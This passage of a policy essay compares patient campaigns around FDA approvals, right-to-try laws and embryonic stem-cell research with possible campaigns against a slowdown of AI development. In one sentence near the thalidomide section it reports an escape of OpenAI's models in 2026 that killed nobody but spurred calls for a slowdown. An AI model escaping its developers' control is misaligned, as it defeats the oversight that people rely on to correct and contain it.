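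The advisers narrowly opposed the drug in March 2022. The FDA called them back in September, which it rarely does, and a senior official asked Amylyx whether it would withdraw the drug if the larger trial failed. The company promised to, most of the advisers then supported approval, and the FDA approved the drug that month. The larger trial failed in March 2024, and Amylyx withdrew the drug within weeks. By then, patients and insurers had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug that didn't work, though it had few serious side effects.

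An AI regulator might be tempted to make the same bargain, allowing early release in return for a promise to withdraw the model if later tests go badly. Unlike a pill, which a company can stop shipping, a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it. Even if a company keeps the model on its own computers, people who rely on it may resist losing it.

In 2008 the FDA gave the cancer drug Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer, but it later moved to withdraw that approval because follow-up trials had not confirmed a benefit. More than 400 patients, relatives and others wrote to the agency, and some questioned its right to interfere. The commissioner withdrew the approval anyway, but an official told Herder that the experience "was Armageddon". In the first 25 years of accelerated approval, only 5 of 93 approved uses for cancer and blood diseases were withdrawn, and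 Avastin's was the only withdrawal that the FDA had to force.

### Elevidys and Vinay Prasad

In 2025 a campaign for access to Elevidys, another Sarepta treatment for Duchenne, continued despite the deaths of patients. Elevidys uses a virus to deliver a gene for a short form of dystrophin. Advisers backed it by 8 votes to 6 in 2023. It then missed its main goal in a trial of 125 boys. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA centre for vaccines and gene therapies, nevertheless overruled his reviewers in 2024 and extended approval to nearly all patients aged four or over.

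Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who had criticised this decision and many others like it, took over the centre in May 2025. Two teenagers who had received Elevidys died of liver failure that year, as did an adult in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy. In July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments, and the company refused but gave in a few days later. Before the request, it had already stopped supplying patients who could no longer walk, and BioSpace's *Lack of Transparency Tarnishes Sarepta’s Sheen as Patient Deaths Trigger FDA Battle* points out that all three people who died had lost the ability to walk.

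The pause lasted less than a week. On July 28 the FDA again allowed boys who could walk to receive the treatment and promised to keep listening to the Duchenne community, according to Fierce Biotech's *Vinay Prasad departs FDA amid conservative criticism, controversy over Sarepta gene therapy*. Prasad left the agency the next day.

Fierce Biotech later noted that Duchenne groups had reportedly taken their complaints as far as President Trump. But the most public attacks on Prasad came from people other than patients, including the right-wing activist Laura Loomer, the former senator Rick Santorum, and a columnist for *The Wall Street Journal*. Loomer called him a "leftist saboteur" and based her case largely on his past remarks about Trump and his liking for left-wing politicians. A person familiar with the matter told ABC17 News that the White House had pressed him to resign. The Duchenne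 groups' complaints were therefore only part of the reason he left.

The victory was also incomplete. Prasad returned 12 days after leaving, at the request of FDA commissioner Marty Makary, according to AABB's *Vinay Prasad Returns as CBER Director* (2025). In November 2025 the FDA limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and gave it the agency's strongest warning, for liver failure. Families therefore kept access for the group in which nobody had died. That decision is defensible on the evidence, whatever the motives behind it. Sales were falling anyway by July 2026, according to *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026).

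### The Huntington's dispute of 2026

Prasad's second departure followed a quarrel over AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease from the Dutch company uniQure. Huntington's is an inherited, fatal brain disease that affects about 40,000 Americans, and no existing treatment slows it. Surgeons deliver AMT-130 into the brain through fine tubes in an operation that takes eight to ten hours.

The evidence came from 24 patients followed for three years. AgencyIQ's *UniQure controversy, Prasad exit leave rare disease field wondering where FDA stands* reports that the 12 on the high dose lost 0.38 points on a standard scale, compared with 1.52 points for similar untreated patients in a separate study. The company's figure of 75% slower decline comes from this comparison. The 12 on the low dose showed no such benefit, and a comparison with sham surgery in the first year had found no clear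 effect either.

UniQure said that the FDA had agreed in 2024 to accept this kind of comparison. In late 2025 the agency told the company that the data would not be enough for an application. Huntington's families petitioned the FDA to keep what they understood as its promise. The agency held to its position in early 2026 and recommended a new trial in which some patients would have sham surgery. In March 2026 an unnamed senior official told reporters that the therapy had failed and that the untreated patients were not a fair comparison. Senators from both parties had already criticised the agency for changing its positions on rare diseases. The day after the official spoke, Makary announced that Prasad would leave in April, and uniQure's shares rose sharply the following Monday.

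Makary had also left by June, when the FDA reversed its refusal and decided that the same three-year data were sufficient, as Bell (2026) reported in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval, reflecting major shifts at FDA*. In September the therapy missed its main goal at four years, according to Nexithon Technologies' *uniQure's Huntington's Gene Therapy Reaches the FDA on a Missed Endpoint* (2026), and the company's shares fell 41% in a day.

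The FDA still accepted the application on November 2. It aims to decide by May 1, 2027, and uniQure is preparing a trial of about 200 people to confirm the benefit, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*. In October the agency announced a plan for more flexible reviews of all rare-disease drugs, as Jensen (2026) reported in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*. Doctors for America (2026), a physicians' group, supported flexibility in how companies gather evidence but not in the requirement that a drug work.

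### What patients did and what others did

Patients contributed most to these campaigns by making it harder for officials to refuse approval. They filled meeting rooms, told officials how much risk they would accept, and gave reporters and politicians someone to defend. This pressure probably changed the decisions on eteplirsen and AMX0035, because the evidence was thin and senior officials were already sympathetic. When officials were unsympathetic, as Prasad was, petitions achieved little until politicians became involved.

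Companies could sometimes get FDA decisions reversed without a patient campaign. In early 2026 the FDA refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna. The agency soon reversed itself after Moderna publicly made its case, though no organised group of flu patients had demanded the vaccine.

Patient campaigns do not always succeed. ALS patients campaigned hard for NurOwn, a stem-cell treatment that had failed its main trial, but in 2023 the FDA's advisers voted 17 to 1 against it, and the company withdrew its application. Histories of famous approvals leave out many cases like this one, so they make patient pressure look more effective than it is.

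If AI politics works similarly, patients could tip a close decision when the government already has doubts about a slowdown, but they would be much less likely to defeat a slowdown that the president and most of Congress wanted. An alliance between patients and AI companies is a greater threat to a slowdown than either group alone, because companies have money and political access, while patients can draw public sympathy that companies can't buy.

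### Thalidomide and the prospect of an AI disaster

Visible harm can also lead to stricter drug rules. Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors in many countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug spared the United States most of this harm, although the company had given trial pills to about 20,000 Americans.

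Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying since 1959 to pass a law against high drug prices and weak testing, but by early 1962 his opponents had greatly weakened his bill. In July *The Washington Post* published the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, and by October Congress had unanimously passed a strong version. For the first time, companies had to prove that a drug worked before they sold it.

The requirement to prove that drugs work had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, since thalidomide was an effective sedative but unsafe. According to Herder, the FDA had begun asking for proof of effectiveness several years earlier. The disaster gave Congress a reason to pass a measure it was already considering. An AI disaster would probably lead legislators to pass whichever bill was ready, whether or not it would have prevented that disaster. People who want a well-designed slowdown therefore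 have reason to draft a bill in advance.

How much an AI disaster would weaken the medical argument against slowing AI depends on who was hurt. The families who defended Elevidys belonged to the same small community as the teenagers who died, and they had accepted the danger in the hope of a benefit. Thalidomide's victims had not agreed to any risk, and the benefits of a sedative were too small to justify the harm. The victims of an AI disaster would probably be more like thalidomide's, because most of them would not be patients waiting for a cure. An executive who then asked for speed on behalf of future cancer patients would have to do so publicly while the victims' families were grieving.

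Advocates would probably narrow the argument to an exemption for medicine rather than drop it. Thalidomide itself returned to use in 1998, when the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy. The agency approved it for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006. Both approvals came with strict rules to keep the drug away from pregnant women. Drug law in general had become stricter, but patients who needed thalidomide still got it. For AI, the equivalent would be tight limits on frontier models with supervised access for medical laboratories.

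If someone used AI to make a virus, the public would have good reason to fear biological models but would also want a vaccine immediately, and AI might be the quickest way to get one. A disaster with an uncertain cause might not settle whether to slow AI, because companies could blame the user or a faulty safeguard. The escape of OpenAI's models in 2026 killed nobody. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, while President Trump kept dismissing such fears, so a near miss may convince people close to the technology but not those in power.

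The effect of a disaster also fades with time. The crowd gathered outside the FDA in 1988, only 26 years after the 1962 law, and by then many Americans believed the agency's caution was killing people.

### A drug, a date and an agency

The comparison is limited mainly because the later campaigns all had a named drug, a decision date and one agency to pressure. Huntington's families know that the FDA plans to decide on AMT-130 by May 1, 2027, and whom to blame if it refuses approval. An international treaty or a cap on computing power would give patients no such drug, date or agency, and to stop a treaty they would have to persuade several governments.

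A law requiring approval before release would change this. A regulator would have to decide by a set date whether the public could use a particular model, and the company could announce beforehand what the model had done for ALS or pancreatic cancer. Patients' organisations already know how to campaign over decisions much like this one. But they would be asking for a tool that might lead to a treatment, whereas the protesters outside the FDA in 1988 wanted drugs they could take.

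## Right-to-try laws and the demand for personal choice

The protesters outside the FDA in 1988 wanted the agency to decide faster. Other campaigners have argued that the FDA should not decide for dying patients, because someone with little to lose may reasonably take risks that the state forbids for others. This argument does not depend on whether any particular drug works. Courts have mostly rejected it, but state legislators have often voted for it.

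### Laetrile

Laetrile, a compound made from apricot kernels, can release cyanide in the body. Its promoters called it vitamin B-17 and said it prevented and controlled cancer. According to the National Cancer Institute, more than 70,000 Americans had reportedly taken it by 1978. Supporters first tried to persuade scientists. In 1970 a foundation got the FDA's permission to study laetrile in people, but the agency soon withdrew its permission, partly because animal tests suggested the drug would not work.

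*Politics and Science in the Laetrile Controversy* (Petersen and Markle, 1979) applies the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's idea that the side losing a dispute tries to bring more people into it. Laetrile's supporters were losing among scientists, so they went to the courts and the state legislatures. They also changed the question from whether laetrile worked to who should decide. Their slogan, "freedom of choice", attracted health-food enthusiasts and the radical right. Nearly all the officers of the leading laetrile group belonged to the John Birch Society, a far-right organisation, but a radical-left group at a New York cancer hospital also took up the cause.

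The slogan worked. Alaska legalised laetrile in 1976, and more than 20 states eventually did so, generally by wide margins. In a 1977 Harris poll, two-thirds of respondents favoured such a law in their own state. Doctors and officials replied that ordinary people lacked the expertise to choose. One psychiatrist told an FDA hearing that the demand for freedom reminded him of his seven-year-old daughter asking to play with matches.

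In 1982 researchers finally tested laetrile in a sizeable trial. Of the 175 patients whose results they could evaluate, one had a partial response, which lasted ten weeks. Seven months after the injections ended, every patient's cancer had progressed.

By then the Supreme Court had already ruled that the drug law had no exception for the dying. Terminally ill patients had sued the government in 1975 to stop it from interfering with shipments of laetrile, and an appeals court had agreed with them that "safe" and "effective" mean nothing for people who will die whatever anyone does. In *United States v. Rutherford*, Marshall (1979) rejected this argument for a unanimous court. He wrote that Congress could have had good reasons to leave out an exception. A drug is unsafe for anyone, dying or not, if its dangers outweigh its possible benefit. Doctors also can't reliably tell who is dying, so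 someone who gives up a real treatment for a useless one may lose a chance to live. One cancer specialist had told the FDA that a patient "can be said to be terminal only after he dies". Marshall also expected swindlers to exploit any exemption, and listed earlier cancer "cures", including turpentine, coloured floodlamps and limburger cheese.

Marshall interpreted only the statute and left the constitutional question to the lower court, which ruled against the patients in 1980. The state laws remained but could not override the federal ban on shipping laetrile between states, and its use fell sharply.

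### Why the constitutional claim failed

The next campaign, by the Abigail Alliance, made a more reasonable request. It wanted terminally ill patients to be able to buy drugs that had passed Phase 1 safety trials. Frank Burroughs founded the group after his daughter Abigail, who had tried and failed to get an experimental drug, died of cancer at 21. The FDA replied in 2003 that the proposal would give almost total weight to early availability, and that cancer patients themselves disagreed about it. The Alliance then sued the FDA.

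The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to deprive people of life or liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court reads this as protecting some rights that the Constitution doesn't list, but only if they are "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition". The government needs a very strong reason to limit a right that passes this test, but almost any rational reason is enough to limit one that doesn't.

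In 2006, two of three appeals judges in Washington found that terminally ill patients had a right to try unapproved drugs. The full court reheard the case and reversed that decision 8 to 2. Griffith (2007) wrote the majority opinion in *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach*. Merrick Garland and Brett Kavanaugh both joined it, so the court did not split cleanly between left and right.

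The Alliance argued from history that until 1962 doctors and patients had judged for themselves whether a drug worked. Griffith answered that nobody had shown these drugs to be safe either, and that American governments had policed dangerous drugs since colonial Virginia passed a law in 1736. He added that people don't gain a right to something just because governments were slow to regulate it, since speed limits are also fairly recent and nobody has a constitutional right to drive as fast as they like.

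The Alliance also compared its members to people who break a law out of necessity, people who fight off an attacker, and people whose rescuers are deliberately obstructed. Griffith thought these comparisons failed because the old rules for such cases cover action that is reasonable or necessary to save a life, and nobody can know that a drug is necessary before its trials are over. He cited an estimate that only 5% of cancer drugs entering trials win approval.

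The Alliance's best analogy was with the right to refuse treatment. It argued that a patient who may refuse a feeding tube and starve to death should also be allowed to try to survive with an unproven drug. Griffith replied that the right to refuse treatment comes from the old rule that forced treatment is an assault, and that a right to be left alone does not imply a right to obtain a dangerous product.

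Judge Judith Rogers, in dissent, thought the majority had merged the question of whether people have a right to try to save their own lives with the question of whether the government may limit that right. She wrote that the right exists and that the government should have to prove its reasons are strong enough before limiting it. Her approach would have made the FDA defend its policy with evidence, but would not necessarily have given patients the drugs.

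The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2008. A patient who sued to stop an AI slowdown would probably do worse than the Alliance, whose members wanted drugs that already existed and were in human trials. But Griffith limited his ruling to the Constitution and told the Alliance to take its case to Congress and the FDA.

### The Goldwater campaign

The Goldwater Institute, a free-market research and litigation group in Arizona, made the case to the states first. It wrote a model bill, called "right to try", that let terminally ill patients ask a company for an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission.

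The timing helped the campaign for right-to-try laws. In March 2014 millions of Americans heard about Josh Hardy, a seven-year-old with cancer whose doctors wanted an experimental antiviral drug for an infection. In *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, a report for Congress, Bodie (2021) notes that the FDA had the power to allow this but the manufacturer refused. The company's chief executive said that an exception for one patient might slow approval for hundreds or thousands of others. After a public outcry, the company changed its mind. Many people still blamed the FDA for cases like his, and that August *USA Today* called for a law that would "cut out the FDA, which now has final say", although the company actually had the final say.

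Colorado passed the first right-to-try law in May 2014. There were 33 such laws by January 2017 and 40 by spring 2018. Legal scholars doubted that the laws could override federal law, and several experts expected them to do little to improve access to experimental treatments.

Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin introduced a federal bill in January 2017 with 43 cosponsors. Its full title included the names of Trickett Wendler, Frank Mongiello, Jordan McLinn and Matthew Bellina, four patients with ALS or Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Bellina, a former Navy pilot with ALS, testified before a House subcommittee that October. By then, the Senate had passed the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator could have blocked by objecting.

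The House was more divided. In March 2018 it passed its own version by 267 votes to 149, largely along party lines (AJMC, *House Sends Right-to-Try Bill to Senate After 267-149 Vote*). President Trump had asked for the law in his State of the Union address that year (The Hill, *Patient groups criticize 'right to try' bill on experimental drugs*). In May the House accepted the Senate's version by 250 to 169. Americans for Prosperity, a conservative campaign group, had warned representatives that it would count the vote on its scorecard (*AFP Calls on House to Pass Right to Try*, 2018). Trump signed the act on May 30. It covers drugs that have completed Phase 1 and are still in testing or under review, which is close to what the Abigail Alliance had failed to win in court eleven years earlier.

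Most patient groups that took a position opposed right-to-try legislation. Nearly 40 groups objected in February, according to *Proposed Right to Try Legislation “Would Likely Do More Harm Than Good”* (2018), a statement from ACS CAN, the American Cancer Society's lobbying arm. By May, more than 100 had signed NORD's letter, *Patient and Provider Orgs Oppose Right to Try* (2018). They argued that the Senate bill set no standards for informed consent and let companies supply unproven drugs for up to a year without telling the FDA. They also objected that the FDA could no longer advise on doses, and could stop a drug's use under the act only by halting all research on it. Their main objection was that the bill would not get patients more drugs, because it was usually the company, rather than the FDA, that refused access.

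Patients disagreed with one another, as they had over AIDS drugs. The signatories included the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, Susan G. Komen and the Treatment Action Group, whose founders had asked the FDA in 1994 for stricter trials of AIDS drugs. The ALS Association did not sign, though ALS was the disease most closely tied to the bill.

In the drug-approval campaigns, patient groups were the companies' most useful allies. But a think tank, a campaign group and a president won right to try in the name of dying patients, against most of the organisations that represented them. Opponents of an AI slowdown might therefore need only a few sympathetic patients who agree to speak, rather than the support of the large disease charities. Right to try was easy to pass, however, because its supporters didn't ask other voters or any powerful industry to give anything up.

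### A popular law that few people use

The act created a second route to unapproved drugs beside expanded access, the older one that goes through the FDA.

| | Expanded access | Right to try |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree, besides the patient's doctor | The company, the FDA and an ethics board | The company |
| When a drug qualifies | During or after any phase of trials | After Phase 1 |
| Recorded use | 16,258 requests granted, fiscal years 2010–2020 | At most 21 drugs, May 2018 to December 2024 |

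The expanded-access figure comes from Bodie, and the other from the FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary*, which lists 12 drugs up to the end of 2022, 4 in 2023 and 5 in 2024. The same drug may appear in more than one period, so the true total could be lower than 21. The two figures measure different things, and some of those drugs may have gone to many patients. The FDA's *Annual Summary Reporting Requirements Under the Right to Try Act* (2022) also requires companies to report how many patients they treated and how many doses they supplied, but the public table counts only drugs. Bellina, one known user, received NurOwn, the ALS treatment that the FDA's advisers later rejected.

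The act never had much to fix. The FDA received 16,380 expanded-access requests in those eleven years and granted 99.3% of them. It did not grant the other 122, or about 11 a year. Removing the FDA's veto could help the patients behind those 122 requests, plus any whose doctors had been discouraged by the paperwork. But the FDA had already reduced the paperwork by 2018, with a form that it expected to take 45 minutes instead of eight hours.

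The act does not require companies to supply anything, and they often have reasons to refuse. They may have made only enough of the drug for their trials. Very sick patients may die while taking it, which looks bad even if the drug wasn't to blame. The act shields companies from lawsuits and limits how the FDA can use the results, but it doesn't relieve shortages of drugs or staff. Some companies also want a regulator involved. Bodie reports that in a 2019 government survey of 29 drug makers, 19 said on their websites that they would consider requests from individuals, and 13 of those 19 required a regulator to review each request.

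None of this made the law less attractive to vote for. Most voters will never look for an experimental drug, but they can easily imagine being told they may not have one. Voting yes lets a legislator appear beside a grateful family instead of having to explain how an FDA refusal differs from a company's. Low use was also not entirely a failure for the Goldwater Institute, since part of its aim was to take the government out of the decision.

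A "right to AI cures" could be popular in the same way, and a legislature might pass such a law without bringing any cure closer. The law could still do harm if it took powers away from a regulator, as the 2018 act did. Voters gave up nothing by supporting right to try, so their votes are also weak evidence of how people would vote on an AI slowdown.

### From the dying to the healthy

Since 2018 several states have extended the idea to people who are not dying.

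Montana has gone furthest in expanding the right to try. A 2023 law dropped the requirement of a terminal illness, so any consenting patient can seek a drug that has passed Phase 1. A second law, in 2025, lets the state license clinics to sell such treatments. The Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, which lobbies for research on ageing, campaigned for the change. Regulators do not treat ageing as a disease, and a healthy 60-year-old who wants to live to 120 would not qualify under a law for the terminally ill. Some people who fund longevity research also invest in AI, so the two causes already share supporters.

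Federal law still restricts what these clinics can do. The 2018 act covers only life-threatening conditions, and a company that ships an unapproved drug to Montana for a healthy customer risks FDA enforcement action, much as laetrile's suppliers did.

Other states have passed laws for individualised treatments, which scientists design for one patient's genes. Arizona passed the first in 2022, and the Goldwater Institute again promoted the idea. A drug made for one person can't go through ordinary trials, so these laws don't require a Phase 1 trial. The FDA can solve this problem when it wants to. In 2025 it took about a week to approve an expanded-access request from doctors in Philadelphia, who then treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with a gene-editing therapy made only for him. If AI makes such treatments cheap to design, many more families will want them, and the FDA may struggle to approve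 requests as quickly.

The laws on stem cells are harder to defend. Texas passed one in 2017 for people with severe chronic or terminal illnesses. Florida's, which took effect in July 2025, lets doctors treat orthopaedic problems, wounds and pain with stem-cell therapies that the FDA has not approved. Patients must sign a consent form, and the cells may not come from an abortion. Someone with a sore knee has many years of life to lose and usually has other treatments to try. Florida also had reason to be careful, since three women lost much or all of their sight after a clinic there injected cells into their eyes in 2015.

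The right-to-try argument was first made for people with weeks to live, and is now made for people with knee pain. If the medical case against an AI slowdown expanded in the same way, it might begin with cancer patients and end with anyone who wanted a better model. Montana has already moved some way in that direction. Its Right to Compute Act, also from 2025, lets the state restrict people's lawful use of computing only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. That is close to the strict test the Abigail Alliance wanted for dying patients, though a state law can't bind Congress.

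### Who consents to the risk

The best argument for right to try is that nearly all of the danger falls on a patient who has accepted it. Some of the risk does fall on other people. In 1977 a ten-month-old girl died, reportedly after swallowing her father's laetrile tablets, and a company that diverts staff to individual requests may delay a drug for everyone else.

Fast AI development differs from right to try because it also endangers people who never asked for a cure. A woman with ALS can accept a risk to her own life but not to her neighbours' lives. So a person can fully support right to try and still want to slow AI.

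People who oppose a slowdown can fairly reply that the patients who would die during the delay haven't consented to it either. A government that slows AI chooses for those patients, just as a company that races ahead chooses for everyone else, so a rule requiring unanimous consent would forbid both.

The reply does show that lack of consent can't settle the matter alone. We let ambulances speed through traffic, although this endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it, because the danger is small and the patient may die without help. But we wouldn't let the driver take a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone in town. The size of the risk from AI and the number of lives it would save therefore matter more than whether everyone has agreed.

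Even so, people who don't want to live with the risk from AI are asking others not to do something to them, like the patient who refuses a feeding tube, while people who want the cures are asking for access to something, like the members of the Abigail Alliance. American law protects the first kind of claim much more strongly, and most people's moral instincts probably do too, though Rogers's dissent shows that able judges can disagree about which kind a given claim is.

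An opponent of a slowdown might object that patients are only asking the government not to stop willing companies from building the technology. The Alliance said much the same about drug companies when it invoked the rule against obstructing a rescuer. Griffith answered that nobody yet knew whether the drugs would rescue anyone. It is even less certain that a future AI model would do so than it was for drugs already in trials.

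A country could slow frontier AI and still let dying patients try any drug that had passed Phase 1, including drugs that AI designed. Based on industry averages for 2011 to 2020, these patients could get a drug about eight years before its approval, while the slowdowns under serious discussion would delay it by a year or two at most. But only about 15% of drugs that pass Phase 1 are ever approved, so most of what these patients took would not help them. They would also still have to find a company willing to supply the drug.

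## The fight over embryonic stem-cell research

The American fight over embryonic stem cells is the closest precedent for a medical campaign against an AI slowdown, because campaigners asked the public to support lifting limits on a whole field of research for the sake of cures that did not yet exist. Right-to-try patients, by contrast, wanted access to specific drugs. Most of the public supported the stem-cell campaigners for most of the fight, but the federal limits still lasted more than seven years.

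### The research and the limits on it

Embryonic stem cells come from embryos about five days old and can turn into almost any kind of cell in the body. James Thomson, a biologist at the University of Wisconsin, first isolated them from human embryos in 1998. Scientists hoped to use them to treat many diseases, for example by growing new nerve cells for people with Parkinson's disease and insulin-making cells for people with diabetes. To get the cells, they had to destroy the embryo, usually one left over from fertility treatment. Many Catholics and evangelical Protestants believed that this killed a human being.

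Congress had forbidden federal funding for the destruction of embryos since 1996, but it was less clear whether the government could pay for work on cells extracted with private money. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush said that it could, but only for existing cell lines, which are colonies of cells that keep renewing themselves. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) put the number of lines at more than 60, though only about 20 ever became available to researchers. In a radio address that week, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (Bush, 2001), Bush also promised $250 million that year for research on stem cells from other sources, such as adults and umbilical cords. The policy did not restrict funding by private companies or states.

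The compromise was popular at first. According to Gallup's *Americans' Views on Stem Cell Research*, 60% of Americans approved of Bush's decision and 34% disapproved. More of the critics thought it too lenient than too strict. Nearly a third of the public said the research was morally wrong but might be necessary.

Congress later tried to loosen the limits. In July 2006 it passed a bill to fund research on new lines from leftover embryos, and Bush responded with the first veto of his presidency. The House fell about 50 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto. In June 2007 he vetoed a similar bill. Both vetoes were unpopular. *What the Public Really Wants on Science*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, cites two polls in which about six in ten Americans opposed the first veto. Gallup found in April 2007 that only 31% wanted him to veto the second bill.

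President Obama lifted the limits by executive order in March 2009. A federal judge stopped the funding again in August 2010, but an appeals court let it continue during its review of the case, as Pew Research Center's *Stem Cell Research in the Courts and on the Campaign Trail* (2010) reported. The appeals court later sided with the government.

Bush could defy the majority partly because most people in it did not feel strongly about the issue. In August 2001 only 12% of Americans were following the debate very closely. In 2006, according to Gallup's *Stem Cell Veto Contrary to Public Opinion*, 42% wanted to ease the restrictions but only 11% wanted no restrictions at all. Religious conservatives, whose support Bush needed, cared much more.

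### How campaigners organised hope

Christopher Reeve, the actor who played Superman, was paralysed in a riding accident in 1995 and spent much of his remaining life lobbying for research. Michael J. Fox, another film star, had Parkinson's. Nancy Reagan, the former first lady, publicly endorsed embryonic stem-cell research in May 2004, a month before her husband died after ten years with Alzheimer's. Her support mattered because she was a Republican and nobody could easily call her indifferent to human life.

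Disease charities campaigned more steadily. The Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation and others formed a coalition with universities and scientific societies to lobby Congress. The heads of national diabetes, cancer and Parkinson's groups signed the official argument for California's 2004 ballot measure.

The charities campaigned for years for cures that had no product and no date. This is evidence against the idea, which follows from Mancur Olson's theory, that people will not organise for such cures. The charities' members already had the diseases, the promised cures were for those specific diseases, and the charities had staff and mailing lists from earlier campaigns. All of this would be equally true of a campaign for AI cures.

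Some hopes for stem-cell research went beyond the science. Most researchers thought Alzheimer's a poor candidate for replacement cells because it damages many kinds of cell throughout the brain. When *The Washington Post* asked Ronald McKay, a stem-cell scientist at the National Institutes of Health, in June 2004 why the public believed otherwise, he answered that "people need a fairy tale".

Hopes for cures also became a partisan issue in the 2004 presidential campaign. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, promised to lift the limits. After Reeve died that October, Kerry's running mate told a rally that people like Reeve would get up and walk again if Kerry won. Nisbet and Markowitz (2014) report in *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* that the share of registered voters who knew Kerry's position rose from 43% to 68% in about a month. Once researchers accounted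 for religion and other factors, a person's party made no significant difference to support for funding between 2001 and 2003, but it did after the 2004 campaign.

In 2002, Democrats and Republicans differed by only two points on whether the research was morally acceptable (Gallup, 2005). By 2007, 60% of Democrats but only 37% of Republicans thought the research more important than protecting embryos, according to Pew Research Center's *Declining Majority of Americans Favor Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (2008). The campaign had made the issue useful to one party, which gave the other a reason to resist.

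Nisbet and Markowitz pooled eight national surveys of about 1,000 people each and found that general beliefs about science predicted support for embryonic stem-cell research better than party did. Among people who expected science to improve life and had few worries about it, 74% favoured the research, compared with 39% of those with many worries and little optimism. A promise of AI cures may likewise persuade mainly people who already like new technology.

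In October 2006 Fox appeared in television advertisements for Democratic candidates, shaking visibly. The radio host Rush Limbaugh accused him of exaggerating his symptoms, which gave the advertisements far more attention than the campaigns could have bought. Claire McCaskill, whom Fox supported in Missouri, narrowly won her Senate race. Many other things helped Democrats that year, so Fox's effect on the result is impossible to measure.

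### The state votes

Campaigners who could not move Bush went to the states, where they needed only a majority of voters.

| Vote | What it offered | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| California, Proposition 71 (2004) | $3 billion and a constitutional right to do the research | 59% |
| Missouri, Amendment 2 (2006) | Protection for any stem-cell research that federal law allows | 51% |
| New Jersey (2007) | $450 million | 47% |
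| California, Proposition 14 (2020) | $5.5 billion | 51% |
| California, Proposition 38 (2026) | $8.4 billion, mainly for research on the immune system | 54% |

Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led the campaign for Proposition 71. The measure created a state agency, the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM), to hand out the money. By late August 2004, supporters had raised more than $10.7 million and opponents $75,000, according to California Healthline's *Campaigns for, Against Measure To Fund Stem Cell Research*. Supporters spent more than $30 million in total.

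Supporters of California's stem-cell measure told voters that the research could produce treatments for conditions affecting half of the state's families, according to Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy*. Most voters had no opinion of the measure until they heard a description of it. When *Los Angeles Times* pollsters read it to likely voters, 54% favoured it and 32% opposed it, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Calif. voters lean toward stem cell measure*.

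The opponents disagreed among themselves. Some objected to destroying embryos. Others thought the plan irresponsible for a state with money troubles, Scientific American reported. The Center for Genetics and Society supported regulated embryonic research but opposed the measure because it gave "a particular set of interested parties" control over public money. Voters who wanted cures had little reason to study such details, and the state would borrow the money rather than impose a new tax.

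Spending in Missouri's campaign was even more lopsided, but the vote was much closer. James and Virginia Stowers, cancer survivors who had founded a research institute in Kansas City, gave nearly all of the roughly $30 million that supporters spent. The amendment nominally banned human cloning, but opponents pointed out that it allowed scientists to clone embryos for research as long as nobody implanted them. It passed by about 50,000 votes out of more than two million.

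Voters in New Jersey, a richer and more liberal state, rejected the bond even though their governor backed it. Opponents there raised the state's debts as well as the moral objection to using embryos, and turnout was low that year. One defeat is weak evidence, but the financial and moral objections together seem to have been stronger than the moral one alone.

The federal limits ended in 2009, but in 2020, when CIRM had run out of money for new projects, California's voters gave it another $5.5 billion. In November 2026 they approved Proposition 38. Zinshteyn (2026) reports in *Voters approve Prop. 38, a billionaire-backed measure for health research* that the billionaire Gary Michelson wrote the measure and was by far its largest donor. Half the money will go to a single research institute, and the only one that now qualifies is one Michelson had largely funded.

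A rich sponsor promising cures can therefore do well in a California election, even when the sponsor's own interest is obvious. AI companies have far more money than any of these sponsors, and it would be natural for them to try a ballot measure to protect medical AI research. But a state measure could not override a federal slowdown, just as Proposition 71 could not make Bush pay for new cell lines.

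### What the polls measured

Support for the research rose while the campaign was at its height and then levelled off. The Center for American Progress reports that, in the surveys Nisbet and Markowitz used, support for "medical research that uses stem cells from human embryos" rose from 35% in 2002 to 58% in 2005, then slipped to 54% in 2006 and 2007. According to Gallup's *Stem Cell Research*, 52% of Americans called the research morally acceptable in 2002, 64% in 2007 and 59% in 2010. The figure was 59% again in May 2026.

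Poll results on embryonic stem-cell research varied more with the wording of the question than with the year. In June 2001 one poll found 58% in favour of using "extra embryos" to find treatments for many diseases, while another found 70% against destroying "live embryos" in experiments, according to BioEdge's *Stem cell support depends on pollster's questions*. A June 2004 poll for NBC News and *The Wall Street Journal* mentioned breakthrough cures for cancer, Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and spinal injuries, and added that the embryos would otherwise be discarded. It found 71% in favour of the research and 22% against.

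The Catholic bishops used a poll in their campaign, International Communications Research's *Stem Cell Research Study 2010*, whose question named no disease and included the statement that "live embryos would be destroyed". Only 38% of respondents supported federal funding. The firm had asked the same question three times since 2004, and support had never risen above 43%, according to PR Newswire's *Americans Want Taxes Used for Ethical Stem Cell Research*.

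Different polls reach different people, so comparisons between them can mislead. Levin (2008), in *Public Opinion and the Embryo Debates*, avoided this problem by putting several versions of the question to the same 1,003 adults. He worked for a think tank that opposed embryo research, but his questions leaned in both directions:

| What the question emphasised | For the research | Against |
|---|---|---|
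| Stem-cell research in general | 69% | 19% |
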